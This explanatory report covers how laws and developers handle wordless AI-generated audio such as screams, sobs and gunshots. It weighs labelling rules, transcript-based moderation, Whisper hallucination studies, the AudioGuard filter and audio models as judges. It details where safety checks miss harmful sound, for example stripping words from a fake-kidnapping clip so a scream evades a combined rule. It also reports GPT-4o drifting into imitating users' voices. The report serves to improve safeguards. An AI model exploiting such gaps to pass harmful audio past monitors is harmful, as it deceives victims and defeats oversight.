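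The US Take It Down Act of 2025 has the same limit. It covers intimate "visual depictions" published without consent, including deepfakes. It does not cover sexual sounds in a real person's voice, although they could humiliate the person in much the same way.

Other laws depend on whether something resembles a real person or event. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice, which it defines as a sound that listeners can readily identify with a particular individual, whether the voice is real or simulated. Because the definition doesn't require speech, it could cover a famous actor's laugh, but not an anonymous scream, even if a parent mistook it for their daughter's.

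The European Union's AI Act has a wider test. It defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Because the definition includes events as well as people, it can cover a fake recording of gunfire at a real demonstration even if nobody speaks. A generic gunshot is harder to classify. It resembles the sound of existing guns but may not resemble any particular gun or shooting, and the definition doesn't specify how close the resemblance to a particular one must be.

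Whether a sound "would falsely appear" authentic also depends on how someone presents it, so the same scream could be a deep fake in a phone call but not in a horror film.

### Labels on synthetic sound

Under the AI Act, a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally to make a deep fake must generally disclose that the content is artificial, but the Act doesn't generally require its removal. For evidently fictional, satirical or artistic work, the disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A radio drama could put the notice in its credits rather than during a murder scene.

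Companies that provide generators have a broader duty to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect its artificial origin, whether or not the audio imitates anything real. This covers a two-second scream as well as a cloned speech, with some exceptions, such as tools for standard editing. The AI Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The mark doesn't have to be audible, so it does little to help someone who answers a phone call without software to check it.

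China requires both labels that people can notice and hidden ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. If synthetic audio could confuse or mislead the public, the provider must add a spoken notice, a rhythmic sound or a prominent on-screen notice. The provider must also record the content's origin in the file's metadata.

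The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) defines a rhythmic label for AI-generated audio as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Wordless audio can therefore be labeled without adding speech. The provider may put the label before the audio, after it or at a suitable point in the middle. For voice assistants, it goes at the beginning or end of a conversational turn. Mandatory standards like this one have nearly the force of law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the text into English.

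The four-beep rhythm is most useful for short sounds because it can be much quicker than a spoken label. A spoken label must mention both artificial intelligence and either generation or synthesis, at a normal pace of about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. At that pace, the six-character phrase 人工智能生成 ("generated by artificial intelligence") takes 2.25 to 3 seconds, longer than the two-second scream it would describe.

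But people have to recognise the beeps. The standard requires the rhythm to be clear and distinguishable, but doesn't fix its pitch, loudness or speed the way American regulations fix the alert tones. This lets a game designer choose beeps that suit the game, but makes the beeps harder to learn. Someone who doesn't know the convention could mistake them for part of the soundtrack, and a listener in another country probably would.

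The metadata label has three values, for content that is definitely, possibly or apparently AI-generated. Platforms must check for it and warn the public when they find it. A Chinese standards committee adopted a separate guide to metadata for audio files on 28 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Audio Content*). Metadata helps when someone uploads a file to a platform, but it is lost when someone plays the sound into a phone.

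The Cyberspace Administration of China's labelling rules let users, such as film studios, request audio without a noticeable label. The provider must first have the user accept responsibility for labelling in a user agreement, then keep records of the transaction for at least six months. The rules also forbid forging labels or maliciously removing them. Forgery is a serious concern with distress sounds because a false AI label on a real recording of someone screaming could persuade listeners not to help.

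### Tests an AI developer could copy

For emergency tones, a developer could copy the *signal* test and block the sound whatever the user's purpose. This would restrict filmmakers relatively little, because American stations can't broadcast the tones in fiction anyway. The developer would need to keep a current list of protected signals for each country it serves. *From the Commission, WEA Questions and Other Matters* (McLane, 2026) reports that the FCC is already asking how to make its alert systems more effective. A signal test can also limit loudness, as American law does by requiring television advertisements to match the average volume of the programmes around them. A signal test can't work for screams or moans, because nobody has standardised them.

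A *depiction* test suits age limits better than bans, except for sexual content involving a child. A developer could limit sexual sounds and prolonged screams of pain to adults, as rating boards do, without deciding whether each request is legitimate. The definitions should name sounds explicitly, because a policy can easily include audio in one sentence and omit it in the next, as Adobe's page does.

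*Likeness* is the right test for a sound that imitates a real person, and for close imitations of alert tones. A developer can approximate the FCC's legal standard of the "average listener" by playing clips to a panel without explanation and asking what they hear. The developer would have to choose its own threshold, because the FCC doesn't specify how many listeners must be mistaken. The EU's wider test of whether content falsely appears authentic would be a poor basis for refusals, because almost every good sound effect is meant to seem real. It makes more sense as a test for when a sound needs a label.

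That leaves distress sounds, ordinary gunshots and sirens, which a developer has to judge mainly by their intended use. A dishonest user can conceal that use. A partial remedy would be to adapt China's arrangement for unlabelled audio. A developer could supply a realistic sob without demanding proof that the user is making a film, as long as the user accepts responsibility for it and the developer keeps a record of the request for six months. The record wouldn't prevent the first fake kidnapping call, but it could help investigators find the caller before many more followed.

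## Checking generated sound through its transcript

A developer who has written rules for wordless sound also needs to find out whether the system's output follows them. The usual method is to check a transcript of the output. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious speech, says modern production systems work this way.

### A threat, a plea and a scream

A speech recogniser transcribes a piece of audio, such as a finished file or the last few seconds of a conversation. A text classifier then scores the transcript for each category of harm. If any score exceeds a threshold set by the developer, the system blocks the audio. Otherwise it lets the audio through.

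Suppose a generated voice says calmly, "I know where you live, and I'm coming tonight." The speech recogniser transcribes this, and a classifier trained on written threats should give the transcript a high score. Shouting the same words would produce the same transcript and therefore the same score. Losing the sound matters little here because the threat is in the words.

Suppose a generated voice sobs, "Mum, please come and get me." The transcript is accurate, but it reads like a message from a teenager who wants a lift home from a party, and nothing in it would lead the classifier to block it. On the phone, the same sentence could convince a mother that her child has been kidnapped, mostly because of the sobbing, which the transcript leaves out.

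A scream usually passes because its transcript is empty or contains only a label such as "screaming", which gives the classifier little information. The recogniser may also transcribe a sentence that nobody said, in which case the classifier evaluates text unrelated to the sound.

### What OpenAI's checks have covered

According to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI ran its existing text moderation model on transcripts of both the user's audio and the replies from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in 2024. The system blocked replies in certain high-severity categories.

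OpenAI added a restriction on erotic and violent speech, which it thought could be more evocative or harmful aloud than in writing. The system blocked the reply if the transcript of the user's request contained erotic or violent language. It could therefore block the sounds of a stabbing if a user asked for them, but not a scream that the model produced unprompted.

In a footnote to the web version of the card, OpenAI explains that its measures against erotic and violent speech "were not designed to include nonverbal vocalizations or other sound effects", such as an erotic moan, a violent scream or gunshots. It also reports some evidence that GPT-4o refuses requests for sound effects more generally, but doesn't give a refusal rate. OpenAI's PDF with the same date contains the passage on erotic and violent speech without this footnote, so someone who read only the PDF could reasonably have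 assumed that the restriction covered a violent scream.

Wordless sound was a normal part of the output of OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks on the user's prompt, frames from the finished video, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. A separate model, trained to reason about content policies, could also block a finished video. OpenAI calls this model multimodal, meaning that it takes in more than one kind of data, but doesn't say whether sound is one of them.

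In OpenAI's tests, these safeguards blocked 95.1% of unsafe videos in the category of violence and gore, and allowed 97.0% of the harmless ones. The figures are for whole videos, so they don't measure how often the system caught violence that was only audible. A difficult case would be a shot of a closed door with someone screaming behind it. The frames would show only the door and the transcript would probably be empty, so the system would depend on the scene description, which might not mention the scream.

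OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published in March, a month before the company withdrew the product, is more specific about the audio. Sora scanned "transcripts of generated speech" for possible violations and blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists or existing works. OpenAI also had internal search tools that could match audio to videos made with Sora, so it was already analysing sound directly to trace where videos came from.

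For GPT-Live, OpenAI aimed to match the safeguards on its text models and added some designed for voice. The system can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show written support resources or end the call. OpenAI doesn't specify whether these checks take in sound, and the GPT-4o footnote is about an older system, so it's unclear whether the new safeguards still miss screams and moans.

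### What recognisers write when nobody speaks

Many speech recognisers are designed to transcribe only words. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Words*, a study from Meta, that these systems' transcripts often omit laughter, sighs, coughs and cries. This is convenient for someone dictating an email, who wants only the words.

Developers often add a *voice activity detector*, a small model that detects speech, and discard audio without detected speech. A detector that works as intended will discard a scream because it isn't speech. Detectors can also discard speech that the transcript check needs. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested this with Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recogniser, on 16 whispered messages. Discarding what a popular detector called Silero classified as silence raised the word error rate from 10.1% to 51.4%. This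 rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text.

Most of the new errors were missing words, so a whispered threat could disappear before it reached the classifier. Another detector, TEN, raised the error rate only to 10.7%. But when Mansoor and colleagues played ten clips of silence and background noise, Whisper still wrote text for two with TEN and for none with Silero.

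Without a detector, Whisper often invents words. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that the part of Whisper that writes the transcript works like a language model. It predicts each piece of text from the sound and the text already written. When the sound provides little evidence, it relies mainly on phrases that were common in training and produces a fluent sentence.

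The invented phrases suggest that the training text included captions from online videos. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these transcripts were "thank you", and another tenth were "thanks for watching", which people say at the end of online videos.

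Whisper has a built-in filter for this problem. It estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech and, by default, discards its text if the estimate is above 0.6. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that much invented text remains even with the filter on (*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, 2026). The table compares their results with the other measurements.

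| Recogniser | Audio without speech | Share with invented text | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, no filter | 42 clips of room tone | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper large-v3, no filter | 600 clips of music | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper large-v3, no filter | 1,168 clips of other sounds | 89.9% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper large-v3, default filter | 800 clips of environmental sounds | 44.25% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
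| Whisper large-v3, default filter | 8,732 clips of city sounds | 76.08% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| Whisper large-v3, mostly default settings | 301,317 mixed recordings | 40.3% | Barański and colleagues |
| Whisper-1, hosted by OpenAI | 10 clips of silence and noise | 10 of 10 | Mansoor and colleagues |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper, hosted by OpenAI | the same 10 clips | 0 of 10 | Mansoor and colleagues |

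The rates vary so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Zolkepli's figures in the table include only transcripts that contain words, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted any text that passed the filter. If Zolkepli had counted every mark, including a lone full stop, the rate would have been 100% for all three kinds of sound. The rates also depend on the choice of recordings and on the filter, which isn't always available. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a program companies use to run models in production, doesn't offer it.

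None of these figures is specific to screams or sobs. Barański and colleagues removed recordings that might contain human voices, and Zolkepli's "other sounds" were also free of voices. The environmental collection includes laughter and crying babies, and the city collection includes gunshots and sirens, but the published rates are for each collection as a whole. Whisper could do better or worse with a scream than with a drill, because a scream is closer to speech.

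Whisper's record may not hold for every product. OpenAI's newer streaming service, in the last row of the table, wrote nothing for any of the ten clips. Ten clips are too few to establish a rate, but they show that inventing text isn't inevitable. OpenAI doesn't name the recogniser behind the moderation checks in its GPT-4o card, so outsiders can't tell how often those checks ran on invented text.

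When a clip contains no words, a transcript that reads "thank you" is worse for a safety check than an empty one. An empty transcript at least shows a reviewer that the clip had no recognisable words, while "thank you" looks like an ordinary polite exchange. Transcription errors can also cause a system to block harmless sounds. Barański and colleagues found that Whisper transcribed one wordless recording as an obscene threat, which a classifier would rightly flag.

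Clip length also affects how often Whisper invents text. Barański and colleagues took 200 recordings and cut or joined them to fixed lengths. Whisper invented text for 52.1% of the one-second clips, 11.6% of the ten-second clips and 62.3% of the thirty-second clips. Fewer than a third of the invented transcripts matched the one for the original recording. A system that checks audio in short pieces could therefore reach different decisions about the same noise depending on where it cuts the audio.

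Researchers have several ways to reduce invented text, but these can make a model miss some real speech. One version of Whisper, trained on non-speech audio, wrote words for only 9.3% of Zolkepli's non-speech sounds. But it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the standard model. Zolkepli got better results by training on both examples where phrases such as "thank you for watching" were really spoken and examples where they weren't. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still invented words for 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

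Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead adjusted Whisper's internal calculations while it ran, without retraining it. This reduced the rate of invented text on the city sounds from 76.08% to 2.74%. In their tuning experiments, the method also made Whisper reject 1.85% of real speech clips.

These repairs make the transcript more accurate but don't help the check detect a scream. By the standard used in this research, the correct transcript of a scream is an empty line, which passes the check.

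### Transcripts that label sobs and laughs

A recogniser can also include labels for sounds in the transcript. *WESR* (2026), a benchmark for this task, has tags for brief events, such as a laugh between two words, and others that mark a stretch of speech. One of its examples marks the words "Oh my face, my face" as crying and adds a separate tag for sobbing. A transcript like this would preserve much of what made the sobbed request for a lift alarming.

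Yang and colleagues trained a recogniser to write seven such labels, for breaths, laughs, swallows, lip smacks, sighs, cries and coughs. On their test recordings it found 88.2% of laughs, 75.4% of sighs and 73.6% of cries. When it wrote "cry", it was right 83.7% of the time. It also recognised ordinary words slightly better than before the training.

The list has no label for a scream or a moan, two of the sounds a policy is most likely to restrict. A developer could add these labels, but would need enough labelled recordings. Crying was so rare in Meta's data that the researchers had to repeat examples and copy them into other voices.

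The check catches a harmful sound only if the recogniser labels it correctly and the text classifier then flags the transcript. If the recogniser labels 73.6% of cries and the classifier flags 90% of the transcripts with that label, the check flags about 66% of all cries (0.736 × 0.90). A better classifier can't raise that figure above 73.6%.

Some evidence also suggests that text models make little use of such labels. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests whether AI systems change their decisions when a speaker's voice should make a difference. A text model that received transcripts with tags for emotions and sound events scored 0.06 (uncertainty range 0.00 to 0.11) on a scale where the words alone produce a score of about zero. A developer could train a moderation classifier to give the tags more weight, but would need tagged transcripts paired with the right decisions.

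### Why developers still use transcripts

One reason to check the transcript is that a company that already moderates text can reuse its classifier, harm categories and reviewers' experience, and has to add only a speech recogniser. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* reports that transcription with a small version of Whisper takes 180 to 220 milliseconds, and the text check another 50 to 100. One of the paper's objections to the method is that people may notice this delay in a live conversation, but it hardly matters to someone waiting for a sound file.

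Text is also easier to review than audio. Moderators can read a one-minute conversation in a few seconds and search thousands of others for the same phrase. Reading also spares them the distress of listening.

The best argument for checking text is that the request is usually in words. A user who types "a terrified scream, ten seconds" has described the sound more precisely than most recognisers could. For a text-to-audio model, checking the prompt is therefore more useful than checking a transcript of the output, and it takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything first.

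A prompt check can't show whether the model produced what the user asked for. A request for a joyful scream may produce a frightened one, and a video prompt about a car journey may produce the sound of a crash that the user didn't request. In conversation, a user may say only "do that again, but louder", which a prompt check can't interpret without the earlier exchange.

Text moderation makes mistakes even when the words are clear. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) describes recorded conversations between people and AI agents, which the researchers checked with Whisper and a language model, GPT-4o. The check rejected 131 of 263 recordings. The researchers reviewed the rejections by hand and reinstated 68 of them, more than half. For example, GPT-4o had misclassified invented stories as sensitive facts about someone's life. A different classifier or better instructions might have done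 much better, but the long history of text moderation doesn't guarantee that it will work well on speech.

Recognisers can also fail when someone changes language. Mansoor and colleagues joined English recordings to recordings in ten other languages and dialects, then ran several recognisers on them with only English selected. Google's Gemini transcriber, Deepgram's Nova-3 and the researchers' own Whisper system lost the other language in 86% to 99% of cases. OpenAI's two live transcription models and Meta's lost it in at most 20%. With the less reliable recognisers, a threat in Arabic after a greeting in English could be entirely missing from the transcript.

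*From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) provides direct evidence that audio works better than a transcript for moderating content that depends on both words and tone. It compared two moderation systems for a video and live-streaming platform, using about 163,000 samples in more than 100 languages. One system received a transcript and information about the context. The other received the same context with audio instead of the transcript, and was better at separating violations from acceptable content. The researchers think that tone, loudness and background noise helped.

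Judging speech by its transcript alone can cause errors in both directions, because a cruel remark may look neutral and a joke may look like a threat. If two friends are laughing as one says "I'm going to kill you", a moderator who hears them is unlikely to worry, but one who only reads the sentence might block it.

The experiment used material from a platform's users, and its results don't show how well either system would handle a scream with no words. Still, if checking transcripts works worse when there is speech to transcribe, it is unlikely to work well on sound without words.

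A developer can detect some of the clips whose transcripts contain too little information to check. If a clip is loud for ten seconds and its transcript is empty, the system can hold the clip for another kind of check. This is less reliable when the transcription model invents text. If it transcribes a two-second scream as "Thank you for watching", which takes about as long to say, comparing the clip's length with the number of words would reveal nothing unusual.

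### OpenAI's filters for voices and music

OpenAI's work on GPT-4o shows that developers can check more than the text of a model's output. In testing, the model occasionally began to imitate the user's voice. In one recording that OpenAI published, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's. A transcript check can't detect this, because the same words produce the same transcript in any voice.

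OpenAI limited the model to a few preset voices that it had made with actors, and built a classifier to compare the generated voice with them as the model spoke. The system stopped the output if the voice didn't match. In OpenAI's tests on English conversations, the classifier had a recall of 1.0, meaning it caught every meaningful deviation, and a precision of 0.96, meaning about 4% of its alarms were false. Precision was 0.95 in other languages, and OpenAI acknowledged that its moderation sometimes ended conversations in those languages unnecessarily.

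Wordless sounds may also have triggered some of the imitations. OpenAI linked several cases to short, often inaudible messages from users who were in noisy places or needed to cough. A check limited to the words in these messages would have had almost nothing to examine.

OpenAI also built filters to detect and block music in the output, mainly because of copyright, and told the model not to sing during the limited early release of Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI didn't publish accuracy figures for the music filters. Like the voice classifier, these filters detected something a transcript can't represent, since the words of a song are the same whether sung or read aloud.

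Both filters had simpler rules to enforce than a filter for distress sounds would. The voice classifier could compare each reply with a short list of approved voices, and the music filters could block all music. A filter for distress sounds would have no list of approved screams to compare against, and it couldn't block all screams because the draft rule allows most of them.

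## Building a classifier that listens to the sound

A waveform classifier labels the sound signal itself, so it can work on a clip without speech. For the two-second scream, it might return scores of 0.93 for screaming, 0.08 for laughter and 0.01 for gunfire. These scores are much more informative than an empty transcript, but the developer still has to decide whether a clip with such scores should reach the user.

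### From a recording to a set of scores

A digital recording is a list of numbers, usually at least 16,000 per second, that measure the air pressure at a microphone. Most classifiers first convert this list into a *spectrogram*, a picture of the frequencies present at each moment. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, calculates the energy at each frequency in every slice, and places the slices side by side. A siren appears as a line that climbs and falls. A gunshot appears as a vertical stripe because it has energy at almost every frequency at once.

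An *encoder*, a neural network that developers have already trained on a large amount of audio, condenses the recording into a shorter list of numbers that describe the sound. Some encoders start from the spectrogram and others from the raw recording. A final layer then calculates one raw score, *f*, for each label. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Audio Tagging under Class-wise Supervision Unreliability*, describe the standard next step, which converts each raw score into a number between 0 and 1:

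*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*f*))

A raw score of 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.5, and −3 becomes 0.05. The classifier converts each label's raw score separately, so the results don't have to add up to 1. If a woman screams during a shooting, the clip can get a high score for both screaming and gunfire. A classifier that had to choose a single label might report only the gunfire.

A score of 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean that 88% of clips with that score contain the sound. To find the actual share, the developer has to collect many clips with scores near 0.88 and count how many contain the sound.

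Talking can hide a wordless sound from a classifier. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) tested a classifier on 40 recordings of crying babies. The classifier recognised 68% of the clean recordings, but only 17% when the researchers added speech that was 5 decibels louder. Using software to remove the speech before classification raised the figure to 45%. A fake kidnapping call, with a man making demands over someone's sobs, would pose the same problem.

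### What training labels exist

A developer needs labeled recordings to train a classifier. The largest public collection is AudioSet, which contains over two million ten-second YouTube clips with 527 labels. Google chose candidate clips by searching video descriptions and content, and annotators then confirmed which sounds they could hear. Google publishes the number of clips for each label and the share that proved accurate in a spot check.

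| Label | Clips | Accurate in spot check |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1,010,480 | 100% |
| Siren | 8,498 | 100% |
| Gunshot, gunfire | 4,221 | 100% |
| Crying, sobbing | 1,462 | 90% |
| Screaming | 1,246 | 80% |
| Groan | 702 | 78% |
| Wail, moan | 215 | 78% |
| Gasp | 329 | 30% |
| Sigh | 321 | 33% |

AudioSet has about 800 clips of speech for every clip of screaming. It has no label for sexual sounds, and its "wail, moan" label is a poor substitute, so a developer who wants to detect sexual sounds has to find or record other examples.

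The accuracy figures are rough because Google's experts checked only about ten clips per label. If eight out of ten were labeled correctly, the label's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Google also warns that labels in the largest part of the training data may be significantly worse.

The spot check counts only wrong labels, as *PSLA* (2021) points out, and missing labels are common. If a film clip contains a scream but the annotators labelled only the music, the classifier learns that the clip contains no scream. *FSD50K* (2020), which introduced a smaller, more carefully labelled collection, cites an estimate that more than half the labels are wrong for about 18% of AudioSet's classes.

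Some kinds of labelling error reduce a classifier's accuracy much more than others. Hou and colleagues built a set of 5,000 carefully checked clips, half real and half AI-generated, then corrupted the training labels at a rate of 50%. With clean labels, a widely used classifier called PANNs was right 85.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 73.9% when they added labels for sounds that weren't there, and to 32.5% when they swapped labels between classes. A method that gives less weight to unreliable classes raised accuracy with swapped labels to 46.1%. Swapped labels are a particular risk for distress sounds, because annotators may confuse a fan's joyful scream with a frightened one.

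Accurate labels don't guarantee an accurate classifier, though. *Weakly Labelled AudioSet Tagging with Attention Neural Networks* (2019) reports average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks clips with a sound above clips without it. Its classifier scored only 0.076 for hiccups, even though every hiccup label in the spot check was correct, and 0.754 for harpsichords, even though only 40% of those labels were correct. Hiccups are short and quiet, which may explain some of the difference. Hou and colleagues' best classifier averaged about 0.5 across all 527 labels.

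Other collections fill some of the gaps. *Vocalsound* (2022) has 3,504 sighs, over ten times as many as AudioSet. *NonverbalTTS* (2025) labels ten kinds of vocalization, including groans and laughter, but not screams or crying. *AudioSet-R* (2025) used language models to relabel part of AudioSet. Classifiers trained on the new labels did better but still confused human sounds with each other.

Even a specialised detector can be much better at finding some vocal sounds than others. *NVV-Locator* (2026) reports an F1 score of 83.7% for laughter but 16.7% for gasps, which are hard to separate from background noise. F1 combines the share of real events the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Because scores can vary this much, a developer shouldn't rely on an average across all vocal sounds when the policy concerns only a few.

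Few training clips are AI-generated, but a safety classifier for a text-to-audio model checks only AI-generated sound. A developer can generate training clips with its own model, but people still have to check what each one sounds like. Hou and colleagues found that when they gave a generator only a label such as "siren", the result was often ambiguous, while more detailed prompts produced clearer sounds.

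### AudioGuard's two branches

*AudioGuard* presents a safety filter of the same name, a test set called AudioSafetyBench, and a taxonomy that includes harmful sound events. The filter has one branch for the sound and another for the words.

The sound branch, SoundGuard, uses an encoder built to tell speakers apart. The researchers left the encoder mostly unchanged and trained a small network on top of it. Their training clips included harmful sound events, some mixed with speech, and recordings of particular voices. SoundGuard returns a score for each of the taxonomy's sound and voice labels.

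The classifier uses an encoder made for voices to detect sounds such as gunshots. When the researchers replaced it with WavLM-Large, which they regard as a stronger encoder, accuracy on non-speech clips fell slightly, from 0.876 to 0.863.

During training, a formula called the *loss* measures how far the scores are from the correct labels:

*L* = −Σ [*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

Here *s* is the score for a label and *y* is 1 if the clip has that label and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all the labels. If a clip contains a scream, a distress score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. If the same clip contains no gunfire, a gunfire score of 0.6 adds another 0.92. Training adjusts the network to make the total smaller, so a confident mistake has much more effect than a hesitant one.

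The other branch, ContentGuard, transcribes the clip with Whisper large-v3 and runs a text classifier, TextGuard, on the transcript. TextGuard is a version of Google's Gemma 3 that the researchers trained to choose between "safe" and the taxonomy's 15 kinds of risk. They also trained it on text they had converted to speech and back, so that it would handle transcription errors. But Whisper large-v3 often outputs words when nobody is speaking, so this branch may add false information about a wordless clip.

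AudioGuard combines the branches with rules that the developer writes. Each rule lists one or more labels with a threshold for each, and applies only if every score reaches its threshold:

(*s*₁ ≥ *τ*₁) AND (*s*₂ ≥ *τ*₂) AND … AND (*c*₁ ≥ *t*₁) AND …

The *s* values come from SoundGuard and the *c* values from TextGuard. *τ* and *t* are the thresholds. Each rule triggers an action, such as allowing the clip, blocking it or sending it for review. The developer ranks the rules by priority and can change them without retraining either branch.

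Suppose a generated voice says, "We have your daughter, send the money now," while someone screams in the background. The numbers here are invented, but AudioGuard might score the clip 0.91 for distress, 0.03 for gunfire and 0.78 for fraud. The developer has written two rules, in order of priority:

1. Block the clip if distress is at least 0.5 and fraud is at least 0.5.
2. Send the clip for review if distress is at least 0.5.

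Both conditions in the blocking rule hold, so the filter blocks the clip. If the user removes the words and keeps the scream, the distress score might stay at 0.91 while the fraud score falls to 0.01. The blocking rule would then no longer apply, and the review rule would send the clip to a reviewer. Without the review rule, the clip would pass.

Joining conditions with AND reduces false alarms but increases misses. A scream in a comedy sketch, for example, doesn't trigger the fraud rule. But if each branch recognises 90% of harmful clips and their mistakes are unrelated, a rule that needs both will catch only 81%. A rule with a text condition should never apply to a clip without words, so the decision for that clip depends entirely on the sound scores.

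A few policies, such as a rule that combines a child's voice with sexual sounds, need only sound scores and no transcript. But AudioSafetyBench tests child voices in speech, so it's unclear how reliably SoundGuard can tell a child from an adult when neither is speaking.

### How far to trust the results

On AudioSafetyBench's non-speech clips, *AudioGuard* reports an accuracy of 0.876 for its filter, compared with 0.749 for Gemini 3 and 0.720 for GPT-Audio, two audio language models prompted to judge safety. The filter took 1.4 seconds per clip and Gemini 3 took 3.2, although the Gemini 3 figure includes sending the clip over the internet. Even 1.4 seconds would be too slow to stop much of a two-second scream that a live assistant had already begun to play.

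The result depends on the thresholds. The researchers tried five settings, using the same value for all the labels each time.

| Threshold | Accuracy on non-speech clips |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.532 |
| 0.3 | 0.863 |
| 0.5 | 0.876 |
| 0.7 | 0.852 |
| 0.9 | 0.629 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the filter probably reacts to sounds that only faintly resemble harmful ones, and at 0.9 it probably misses many harmful sounds. Accuracy hardly changes between 0.3 and 0.7, so a developer doesn't have to find an exact value.

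The comparison with Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio is less convincing. Under the prompt printed in the paper, the model had to label the speaker as a celebrity, a child or unknown, and then classify the content as safe or as one of the same 15 kinds of risk. The prompt doesn't mention sound events, so a model that recognised a scream had no "distress" category to choose and might have answered "safe" because nobody had said anything harmful. The researchers don't explain how answers in this format could match labels such as gunfire, or whether they used a different prompt for non-speech clips. A prompt that listed the six groups of sound events would be a fairer test.

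Some of the figures also contradict each other. The text gives SoundGuard's accuracy on non-speech clips as 0.815, while the table gives 0.875. Gemini 3 scores 0.749 on these clips in the main results but 0.573 in the table of sound-only results. The two should match, because the paper counts only the sound label for clips without speech. On a separate set of clips made with ElevenLabs, AudioGuard is reported to label both the sound and the words correctly 89% of the time, but to label the sound correctly only 79% of the time. That is impossible under the paper's definition, because every clip with both labels correct also has the sound label correct.

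These discrepancies may be reporting errors. AudioGuard has the best result on non-speech clips in both tables, but its lead over Gemini 3 could be 13 percentage points or 30, depending on which table is right.

It's also hard to tell how well SoundGuard would work outside the researchers' own collection. They gathered the harmful sounds themselves and trained SoundGuard on similar material. If the training and test clips came from the same sound-effect libraries, similarities in recording quality or editing could have helped it. The researchers also tested it on four outside benchmarks, but these mainly cover harmful speech and attempts to get around safeguards, so none of them independently tests it on screams or gunshots.

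The researchers also removed the clips that people found hardest to judge, keeping only those on which all three annotators agreed. This gives clean labels, but in the listening experiments people often disagreed about screams. A product will generate many sounds that the researchers would have excluded from this test.

### Audio language models as judges

Instead of training a classifier, a developer can play a clip to an audio language model and ask whether the clip breaks the rules. This is convenient because the model can take the written policy along with the sound. Researchers also use such models to grade other systems' spoken answers. According to *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), these methods typically assume that a model with access to audio reliably uses the voice. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often fail to do so.

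Models are best at naming obvious types of sound. *SCENEBench* (2026) gave five models about 4,000 clips of coughs, cries, laughs, sneezes and yawns, and asked them to identify which of these sounds each clip contained. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the sounds.

| Model | Cry | Laugh | Yawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 90.7 | 98.0 | 0.0 |
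| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2 | 69.0 | 97.2 | 86.4 |
| Gemini | 65.2 | 65.3 | 7.5 |
| Desta | 11.2 | 64.1 | 7.0 |

The model that was best at recognising crying and laughter didn't recognise any yawns. A developer who tested it only on laughs would not have discovered this.

Dedicated classifiers can match language models on broad categories. *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compared both on 2,242 everyday sounds. For 11 broad categories, such as sirens and doorbells, a classifier called SSLAM had an F1 of 87.3% and the best Gemini model had 85.6%. For 23 specific types, such as a police siren or an ambulance, Gemini scored higher, at 56.7% to 38.0%, but all the language models struggled with sirens. Some Gemini models tended to default to "police" and others to "ambulance".

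The best Gemini model also recognised 99% of yells, but the task was easy because the alternatives included doorbells and running water. A safety filter has to distinguish a yell from a scream or a cheer.

Models do much worse when they have to judge emotion. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could identify seven emotions in recorded speech. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was right 44.3% of the time. On average, the models recognised only 15.0% of fearful clips, about the same as guessing. *VocalGrad* (2026) tested whether listeners notice changes in a voice. People were right 94.4% of the time and the best model 51.8%, while guessing would give 50%.

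In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), models did very well when speakers described their pain in words, but failed to detect it from the voice alone. OpenAI's gpt-realtime answered "Pain" for 85.0% of the clips without pain, while most other models answered "No pain" for almost every clip. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) similarly found that models depended mostly on words to identify emotions.

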